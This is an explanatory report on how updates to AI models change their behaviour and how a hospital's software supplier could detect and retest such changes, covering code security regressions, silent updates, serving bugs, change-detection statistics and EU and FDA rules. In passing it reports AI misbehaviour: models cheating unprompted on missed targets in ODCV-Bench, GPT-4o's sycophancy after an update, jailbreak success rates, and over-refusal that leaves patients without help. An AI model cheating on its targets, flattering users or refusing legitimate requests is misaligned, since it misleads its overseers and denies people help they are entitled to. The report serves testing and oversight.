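Models that write software can also get worse without their users noticing, because a program can work and still be easy to attack. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) followed seven model families through three successive releases each. They had 32 models attempt each of 119 programming tasks 100 times. One test checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

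The main measure is the gap between how often programs work and how often they both work and are secure. For a single attempt, this is the share of programs that work but are insecure. The gap fell from 30% to 13% across OpenAI's main models. Google's models went from writing working code in 69% of attempts to 94%, but the share that was also secure rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed and stood at 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every family's newest main model wrote working, secure code more often than its first. Every family also clearly narrowed the gap on at least one measure, but none closed it.

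Progress was less steady when the models had 50 attempts at each task. The gap is then the share of tasks where at least one attempt works but none is both working and secure. At the middle release, it widened by 7.4 points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot. By the newest release, Z.ai's gap was 7.7 points narrower than at the start, and the other two were no longer clearly different from their starting levels. Comparing only the first and last releases would hide the widening, but it would have affected customers who upgraded to the middle release. Qwen's widening may partly reflect a change in the type of model, since its middle release was a specialised coding model that didn't reason before answering. Z.ai's and Moonshot's middle releases were not specialised in this way.

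Averages also hid declines on particular weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier ones on tasks that involve searching text. The earlier models wrote code that ran a plain search, while the newer models' code treated the user's search term as a pattern with its own rules, which lets an attacker enter a pattern that ties up the computer. Some weaknesses were tested with only one or two tasks, so these results are more useful as warnings than as measurements. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security checks whenever they change models.

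Older results on code quality are similar. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared Python programs written by pairs of models on two sets of tasks. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o improved correctness by 4.15 points on short algorithm problems but reduced it by 12.19 points on more realistic programming tasks. On the realistic tasks, the rate of missing imports (the lines that load a library) or declarations rose by 51.64 points. A program without a necessary import fails when it runs, so this probably explains much of the drop in correctness.

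Moving from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o mini improved correctness on both sets, but the new code ran more slowly on 80.49% of the algorithm problems. On the realistic tasks, it was slower in 15.35% of cases and faster in 21.14%. Abbassi and colleagues queried these models in January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much the assessment of an update can depend on the choice of test.

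### Evidence that newer models are safer

Newer models seem to resist jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, with the clearest trend within a model family. It counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the harmful question, so replies that sounded cooperative but were useless did not count. The trend may partly reflect developers training newer models against attacks that were already public. But Santos de Moura and colleagues cite earlier work in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently improve resistance to adversarial inputs.

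Some behaviour is fairly stable from one version to the next. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance differ more between model families than between generations of the same family. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, unsafe answers on one test stayed below 0.12%, while the over-refusal rate rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. The paper concludes that one version is reasonably representative of its family. That may be good enough for choosing a supplier, but it is a poor reason to skip retesting. Similar averages can hide many changes in individual answers, and even this small rise in over-refusal means more patients are refused help.

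These findings are compatible with the rises in ODCV-Bench because the tests measure different behaviour. In a jailbreak test, someone asks for a harmful answer and the model passes by withholding it. In ODCV-Bench, the user has an ordinary job to do and nobody asks for wrongdoing, so the model fails only if it cheats unprompted. Similarly, a programmer who gets insecure code has usually asked for nothing improper, so the model has no harmful request to refuse. Training a model to refuse such requests may therefore do little to make it honest about a missed target.

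GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation. It misbehaved in 25.0% of runs when the instructions only stated the target and 17.5% when they demanded the result. Li and colleagues suggest that forceful demands can trigger a model's refusal training while softer wording does not. The difference is only three runs out of 40, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases of models that handle images and text. It reports that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer standard refusals than their predecessors. Its harm scale puts refusals in the lowest category, so a model can score well by refusing to answer. If the hospital's assistant refused to discuss breathlessness, its response would count as harmless on such a scale, even though the patient needed to be told to call an ambulance.

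## Finding out that a supplier has changed something

The hospital can retest its assistant after an update only if it knows about it. Suppliers announce some changes, and customers can detect some of the others by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers.

### What suppliers publish

Developers publish much less about changes to models already on sale than about new models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documents of nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a changelog, but most entries covered launches and prices, and only two developers marked changes that affected safety. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author later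 audited the evidence.

DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded these in public release notes, so customers who read the notes could follow the changes. People who use a chatbot have less information, because none of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

A customer who buys a model through a host needs the host's notices as well as the developer's, because the host can have different retirement dates and settings. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently there. Of seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at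 which it ran each model.

A published safety test helps the hospital only if someone can link the result to the system that answers its patients. Researchers call this link a chain of custody. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, looked for one in the public documents of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 met the full criterion, which requires a supplier to identify the exact version it tested, show customers which version is answering them, and explain which changes lead to new tests or limit the old results.

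The same paper describes four small probes of live systems. One looked at replies that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing, and another compared DeepSeek V3 across endpoints (the addresses at which suppliers offer a model). The third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated fixed prompts over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in all these respects. According to the paper, however, nobody can attribute the variation to a particular cause, such as different weights, prompts or filters, because the suppliers don't publicly tie the live system to a tested version.

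Anthropic came closest to a chain of custody in Abraham and Bucknall's sample. It states that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots. Customers still have to trust that the API serves the snapshot Anthropic tested. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from the contents, so customers can check for themselves later that the files are identical.

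OpenAI attaches a code called `system_fingerprint` to some responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months. They concluded that no endpoint, including dated snapshots, was stable enough for a safety claim to rely on its name. A new code shows that OpenAI changed the configuration, but the answers may have stayed the same.

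### Three bugs that Anthropic's own tests missed

Suppliers sometimes don't know that they have changed a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs in the company's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug appeared on 5 August, when the router began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which sent many more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some users were affected much more than others because the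 router tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server.

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude then occasionally produced out-of-place text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The errors lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

A repair exposed the third bug. Claude's serving software picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a shortlist of the most probable ones. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. On 26 August 2025, it released what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. The software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, and this shortcut sometimes returned completely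 wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its page of updates on the incident, reported that the company had identified the causes.

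Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and canary releases, in which a small group gets the new version first. It says these missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give the right answer. The problem was also hard to detect in the early weeks because it affected few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a benchmark of 1,000 questions sends about eight there. Even if Claude got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than a point, and ordinary variation between runs can hide that.

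Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations, for privacy reasons, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its live systems.

A similar episode in 2026 involved only the product built around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic made three unrelated changes to Claude Code in March and April, which affected different users at different times but did not affect the API or the model weights. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open about this and said its postmortem had documented the causes in full. A customer who monitored only the API would have found nothing wrong, so the hospital should send at least some of its test messages through its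 own app.

### An early measurement and its problems

The best-known early study of changing models, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), is evidence of how much an update can change a model, but not of a silent update. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), the study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 "without any version change". The quoted phrase is wrong. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared explicitly different versions.

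Critics also objected that part of the fall came from a change in format. The test ran each answer exactly as it arrived, so correct code failed if the newer version had put formatting marks around it. The marks would break any software that expects bare code, but they don't mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Chishti and colleagues report a smaller case of their own. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could explain the result.

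### Comparing two sets of answers

Most models generate each token partly at random, so a single different answer is weak evidence that the supplier has changed the model. A two-sample test compares many answers collected on two dates and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

Suppose the software firm sends the message about the swollen calf 20 times when the hospital approves the assistant, and 18 of the answers tell the patient to call an ambulance immediately. A month later, with the same prompt and settings, only 11 of 20 do. The firm pools all 40 answers, splits them at random into two sets of 20, and repeats the split thousands of times. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which month an answer came from, so the random splits show how large a gap chance can produce. About 3% of them give a gap of seven or more.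 The firm would therefore conclude that something had changed if it used the common threshold of 5%, but not if it used 1%.

This works when the firm can mark each answer as right or wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for any kind of text, which lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they match. If answers from the same source match each other more than they match answers from the other source, the two sources probably differ. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the test detected compressed and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. It was much less likely to detect a model running at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision.

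In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave measurably different answers from Meta's published weights, and a few differed as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

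The software firm can use the same approach on the hospital's open-weight filter by running its own copy and comparing it with the cloud host's. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that relies on a local copy, developed by Zhu and colleagues. The tester takes one answer per prompt from the host and typically 100 from the copy, then checks where the host's tokens rank among the copy's. If both run the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. The firm has no copy of the large main model, so it can only compare that model's answers with its earlier ones.

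### False alarms from daily testing

With a 5% threshold, a test raises an alarm 5% of the time even when nothing has changed. A firm that tests every day should therefore expect about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Staff who have to investigate this many false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarm.

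A 1% threshold would cut false alarms to three or four a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the firm could use a threshold of about 0.014%, which is 5% divided by 365. But a test this strict misses more real changes unless the firm collects more answers each time.

Another solution is to let evidence build up over several tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects 800 very short answers every few hours and compares them with a baseline. It uses statistics designed for repeated checking and raises an alarm only when the combined evidence since the baseline passes a threshold. In trials on models the researchers hosted themselves, the monitor detected a new model family, version, serving program or precision at the next test. It took 18 tests to detect a small change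 in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

On commercial endpoints, the same monitor flagged a change in almost every test of one host's copy of Kimi K2, but none at the endpoint run by the model's developer. A host that spreads requests over varied hardware can trigger constant alerts, which are no use for spotting updates. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

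### Cheaper methods

Some suppliers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens with each answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors used these to detect changes by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token back, and comparing the average log probabilities from two sets of ten such requests. This works because retraining or compressing a model usually alters weights throughout it, which shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt.

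They tried the method on slightly altered copies of five small models. An altered copy scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning, was harder to detect. The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

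The paper puts the cost of hourly monitoring at $0.14 a year. Its token counts and prices imply that this covers one request an hour, so a full set of ten takes ten hours to collect. Sending all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still trivial.

The researchers then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months. They had no list of real changes to check against, so they used a very strict rule that required the signal to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They still found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. When they asked some suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

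None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which seems to conflict with the unstable fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis found. Both results could be right if OpenAI often changes its configuration with little effect on the answers, because a rule this strict would miss small effects.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without token probabilities. At temperature 0, a small update usually leaves the first token of an answer the same, because the same token still has the highest score. But on a prompt where two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a small update can change the first token.

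For example, suppose two tokens both score 5.00 and an update raises one of them to 5.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take a huge number of answers. The model divides the scores by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.001 the gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of 10, and the probability rises to 99.995%. A prompt that used to produce either token now nearly always produces the one whose score rose.

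The researchers found such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that gave different answers. This worked on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. Each later test sends five of these prompts three times each. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, all three responses match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000. The method scored 90% on a similar set of altered models. Running a full test every hour would cost about $2.20 a year.

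Eight of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change during 23 days of daily tests. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. The company had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

### What these tests can miss

Small tests are least reliable when a fault affects only a few requests. During the first weeks of Anthropic's routing bug, a test of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of including any that went to the wrong servers. Even a test of 250 would have included only about two.

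*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the related problem of a supplier secretly sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Its method first adjusts for differences that affect every answer, such as an unusual temperature setting, then counts the answers that still look improbable for the advertised model. It flags the endpoint if there are more of these answers than honest suppliers would produce. The paper reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few requests.

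A contract may also limit what a customer can test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking. The software firm should get written permission before it sets up a monitor.

An alarm also does not show whether the change matters to patients. Moving a model to new hardware may set one off without changing any advice. A small edit to the system prompt could remove the instruction to call an ambulance but barely change the reply to "x". The firm can use a cheap monitor to decide when to run the hospital's own test messages early, but it should also run them on a fixed schedule.

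## Deciding how much to test again

Few organisations have the resources to repeat every test after every update, but one that tests nothing relies on results from a system it no longer uses. Suppose the hospital has 200 test messages and collects five answers to each, and a nurse takes two minutes to mark each answer. A full retest then takes about 33 hours. If the assistant changes 30 times a year, full retests would take 1,000 hours. Running a full retest for the four riskiest updates, and only the 20 most urgent messages for the other 26, would take about 220 hours.

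It is hard to know which four updates are the riskiest. Suppliers' descriptions help, and several laws and standards are meant to separate risky updates from minor ones, but any of these can misclassify a harmful update as low-risk.

### What changelogs show

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, studied 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI listed in their changelogs between October 2023 and January 2025. According to its summary, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, 61.1% of these updates could increase systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

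These percentages can't be shares of the 143 updates, because 87 updates would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The Society may have counted separate changes within each entry. It also defined "could increase" broadly enough to include new features, greater ability and wider availability, so launching an existing chatbot as an iPhone app might qualify. The Society classified updates by type and reports no safety tests of the updated models. It found that their accuracy had risen since their first release, by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

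The Society proposes three levels of scrutiny. Updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would need a simplified one, or none. Developers would be "encouraged" to release safety improvements, but the Society doesn't specify how much testing these would need.

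The weakness of this approach is that a changelog describes only what the developer meant to change. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it might well have counted as a minor improvement. Yet the Society uses the sycophancy that followed as its leading example of why updates need more oversight. Anthropic's three serving bugs would not have appeared in a changelog until someone found them. The Society recognises part of the problem, and warns that developers need to measure changes properly so that large jumps in ability don't escape review.

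### Changes planned in advance

Under the EU AI Act, whether a changed high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment depends partly on whether the supplier planned for the change. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, here the software firm. The hospital's assistant might be high-risk, for example as a medical device. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a legal commentary, the provider makes that classification itself, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities.

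A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A hospital that makes such a change, perhaps by using the assistant to decide who gets an early appointment, can become responsible for the provider's duties.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that sells a high-risk system for ranking job applicants and then replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one. Accuracy changes significantly, but whether the change is substantial depends on whether the vendor planned for it in the original assessment. An employer using the system could also lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings, which might change the risks without any new code or training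 data.

Providers therefore have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment. A firm that wrote "we may move to newer versions of the main model" could try to argue that almost any replacement was planned. A plan is more useful if it also lists the tests the new version must pass. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

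The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers plan for changes in a similar way. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan's test methods. Other changes may need a new application if they could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

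This works best for changes that the manufacturer controls. It can describe how it will retrain its own filter on next year's messages. It can't say much about a successor to the main model if another company has yet to build it, but it can decide in advance how it would test one.

Planning also does little about side effects on other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and passes the score to other systems. A second system advises on anaesthetic doses, and a third monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those at high risk. The supplier of the first system retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The supplier planned this update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification.

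The ward system can still get worse. Suppose it uses its more sensitive alarm for patients with a risk score above 10%, a cut-off that its supplier has tested only with the old scores. An 80-year-old who used to score 12% now scores 9%. The new estimate may be more accurate, but she now gets the less sensitive alarm although her condition is the same. A retest of the updated system alone would show an improvement.

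The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An update could therefore bring the assistant under the rules, which gives the software firm a reason to describe its updates as small.

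### Changes large enough to need a new assessment

The developer of the main model may have separate obligations. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. It names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

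Developers who sign the Code run light, often automated tests at points they choose, such as after a set amount of training or when they give the model new tools. They repeat the full assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change or new information has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. Further training, more computing power per answer, a serious incident and a new use of the model can all provide such grounds. If they made the change deliberately, they have to finish the assessment before releasing the update. They then send a report to the AI Office.

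The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about a month, for most evaluations. The five developers in The Future Society's study each published nearly two updates a month on average, so a developer that fully evaluated every update, one after another, would fall further behind each month.

The Code has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must meet three conditions for each risk:

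- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators, and its developer can skip some reports. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code came out. This rule makes it harder for a developer to let small increases in risk build up by comparing each version only with the one before, though the exception for older models is generous.

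The second condition appears to be about ability, but a model can become less safe without becoming more able, as happened with the Qwen model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned. A benchmark of ability alone would not detect this. The third condition should catch a loss of safeguards, but it covers only differences the developer knows about and effects it could reasonably foresee.

Measuring the size of the change might not solve this. In a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues discuss how hard it is to say when a model's behaviour has changed enough to make it a new model. They recommend experiments to test whether measures of how much a model has been altered, such as the amount of fine-tuning, predict changes in its behaviour. The damage that Guo and colleagues did with very little fine-tuning is some reason to doubt that they do.

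Like the UK Code, ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends new testing for major updates. It doesn't define "major", so developers have to judge which updates qualify. It also recommends that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs. This early access is for organisations that run or deploy the system, such as the software firm and the hospital, not for patients.

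### When the supplier says nothing

None of these rules reliably makes the hospital retest after a silent update. Under the AI Act, an unannounced change can still be substantial, but the software firm can assess only the changes it knows about. Schnurr also treats it as unsettled how changes to a general-purpose model affect the high-risk systems built on it. An FDA plan has the same limit, since a manufacturer can't check an unknown change against its plan.

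The Code of Practice leaves the decision to the developer, which knows about its own deliberate changes. However, the report goes to the AI Office, and the developer publishes a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could follow the Code and never tell the hospital that its assistant now answers questions about breathlessness differently, because that change has little to do with systemic risks such as weapons or cyberattacks.

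ETSI comes closest to helping. Like the UK Code, it includes a duty to re-run evaluations, but it also says that both developers and operators "should" monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security. The hospital can reasonably treat an alarm from such monitoring as a reason to retest. It should also write its own triggers for retesting into the contract with the software firm, including notice of changes to filters, prompts and serving software. A full retest at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, would cover changes that nobody reported or detected.

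### Matching the tests to the change

Knowing which part changed helps the hospital choose its tests. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, groups the risks of language models in fields such as healthcare into six categories:

- factual errors and omissions
- harmful advice, or advice outside the product's purpose
- privacy and security failures
- bias
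- instability after changes
- deliberate or accidental misuse

Zhou pairs these with types of test, such as questions with agreed answers for factual errors and collections of hostile prompts for misuse. The framework comes from a literature review and work on an assistant for clinical research software, so it supports decisions about what to test better than estimates of how many faults the tests will find.

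For someone planning a retest, instability differs from the other five categories because it concerns the cause, an update, while the others are ways an update can do damage. The table below uses those five categories to suggest tests for five kinds of change. The pairings are a judgement based on the failures described so far, and an organisation with different risks would need to adapt them. "Urgent messages" are the hospital's 20 most important cases, including the patient with the swollen calf.

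| What changed | Tests to run every time | When to run the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Main model: new version or fine-tuning | Everything, including hostile prompts, privacy, and equal treatment of different groups of patients | Always |
| System prompt | Urgent messages; questions affected by the edit; requests the assistant should decline | If the edit removes or rewords a safety rule |
| Filter or its cut-off | Urgent messages; content it should block; harmless messages that sound alarming | If the filter starts to screen a new kind of text |
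| Serving software, hardware or numerical precision | Urgent messages, repeated; filter cases near the cut-off; harmful requests | If the main model's precision falls, or answers differ by more than chance |
| Tools or documents | Urgent messages through to the nurse's pager; questions that use the changed source; documents with hidden instructions | If a new tool can take actions or read patient records |

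The retirement of the main model's snapshot belongs in the first row. The software firm should start testing early in the notice period, in case the recommended successor fails and the firm has to test another model.

The cloud host's Friday security patch belongs in the fourth row. The firm needed until Tuesday to test the filter fully with the new software, but a nurse can mark five answers to each of the 20 urgent messages in a little over three hours. The firm could run that test and the filter cases near the cut-off on Friday, install the patch if both pass, and finish the other tests by Tuesday. A hundred answers would probably reveal that the filter now blocks messages about breathlessness, but they could easily miss a fault that affects one request in a thousand.

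A new discharge leaflet needs much less testing. The hospital can ask the assistant the questions the leaflet answers, then run the urgent messages. Renaming a field in the duty roster belongs in the same row, even though it doesn't look like a change to an AI system. A single test message that should page the nurse would expose the fault.

If the hospital's monitoring raises an alarm and the supplier can't explain why, the hospital won't know which row applies. The cautious choice is then to treat the change as a new main model. This will sometimes waste 33 hours of testing when only the hardware has changed, so prompt explanations from suppliers are worth paying for.

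Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates reduces the share of correct answers by one percentage point, and the hospital accepts any fall of up to two points from the previous version. Every update passes, but the assistant ends up ten points worse than the version the hospital originally approved. If the hospital also compared each update with that original version, it would find the problem by the third update.

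### Updates meant to improve safety

A supplier's "safety update" label is a poor reason to test less, because the update may reduce one kind of harm while making the assistant refuse patients who need help.

Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 messages a month, and 20 of them contain threats or abuse. The old filter catches 15 of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other messages, or about ten. The new version catches 19 but wrongly blocks 0.5%, or about 50. Its publisher can truthfully advertise that detection has risen from 75% to 95%, but the update also blocks about 40 more harmless messages a month in exchange for catching four more abusive ones. Some of those harmless messages are probably from frightened patients.

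Samwald and colleagues recognise the general problem in the Code's opening principles, which favour safety measures that target a risk while preserving useful abilities, such as reducing biosecurity risks without unduly limiting biomedical work. But the three conditions for a "similarly safe or safer" model don't include a check for wrongful refusals. A model that refused more medical questions could score lower on a benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge, and so look safer.

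A safety update to one part can also make another part fail. The hospital's filter screens the assistant's answers as well as patients' messages. Suppose the developer trains the main model to be more direct about emergencies. The assistant now tells the patient with the swollen calf that she may have a blood clot, that it could kill her, and that she must call an ambulance. The filter, which nobody has changed, gives the word "kill" a high score and replaces the answer with an apology. The developer's tests would show better advice, and the filter publisher's tests would show no change. Someone would have to send a test message through the whole app to find out that the patient never sees the answer.

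## Comparing the old version with the new one

The most direct way to find out what an update changed is to run both versions on the same test cases and compare the results case by case. With a hosted model, the customer has to do this before the developer retires the old snapshot. After a silent update, the old version is gone and saved answers are the only record of how it behaved, so testers should keep every answer they collect.

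The software firm that makes the hospital's assistant might sell it to several hospitals and keep a larger test set than any of them. The examples below assume that the firm's test set has 1,000 cases.

### Writing the requirements first

Before running any tests, the firm should write down what the assistant has to do and how often it has to succeed, because people who have already seen the results can find a reason to accept almost any of them.

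Chishti and colleagues, at the Norwegian university NTNU, propose a framework for organisations that depend on other companies' models. A "production contract" sets a measurable threshold for each thing the model must do. A test suite groups test cases by risk, and a "compatibility gate" holds the update for review if any group misses its threshold. In their example, a coding assistant must pass certain mandatory tests and more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time, and never write code that fails a security check.

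Separate thresholds stop gains in one group from making up for losses in another. The firm's contract might look like this, with thresholds that are only illustrative:

| Group | Cases | The assistant must | The update fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent symptoms | 100 | Tell the patient to call an ambulance, and page the nurse | Any case gets worse and repeat tests confirm it |
| Medicines and doses | 200 | Match the answer agreed with a pharmacist | It suggests any dangerous dose, or gets under 97% right |
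| Harmless messages that sound alarming | 200 | Answer the question | It refuses more than 2% |
| Threats, abuse and harmful requests | 150 | Block or decline | It handles under 95% properly |
| Routine questions | 350 | Answer correctly and clearly | It handles under 95% properly |

Chishti and colleagues tried their framework by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts and running each three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across the models, but tasks that needed structured output varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. They call the trial exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition. They also don't know how many runs are enough or how to tell whether a set of prompts covers the behaviour that matters. The trial shows that a small team can follow the procedure, but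 it doesn't show how many regressions the procedure would catch.

### Running each case several times

The firm should test both versions with the same cases and the same harness, the program that sends the cases and scores the answers. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on testing models that predict how a scene will develop, reports that revising the harness changed which tests passed even though the weights stayed the same. If the firm has to change its harness, it should retest the old version with the new harness.

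Language models also give different answers to the same question, so some cases will flip even when nothing has changed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 twice on the same 18 flawed problems. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but seven verdicts changed, with four correct rejections lost and three gained. Anyone who mistook the second run for a new version would have counted four negative flips. On another set of 20 flawed problems, only one verdict changed.

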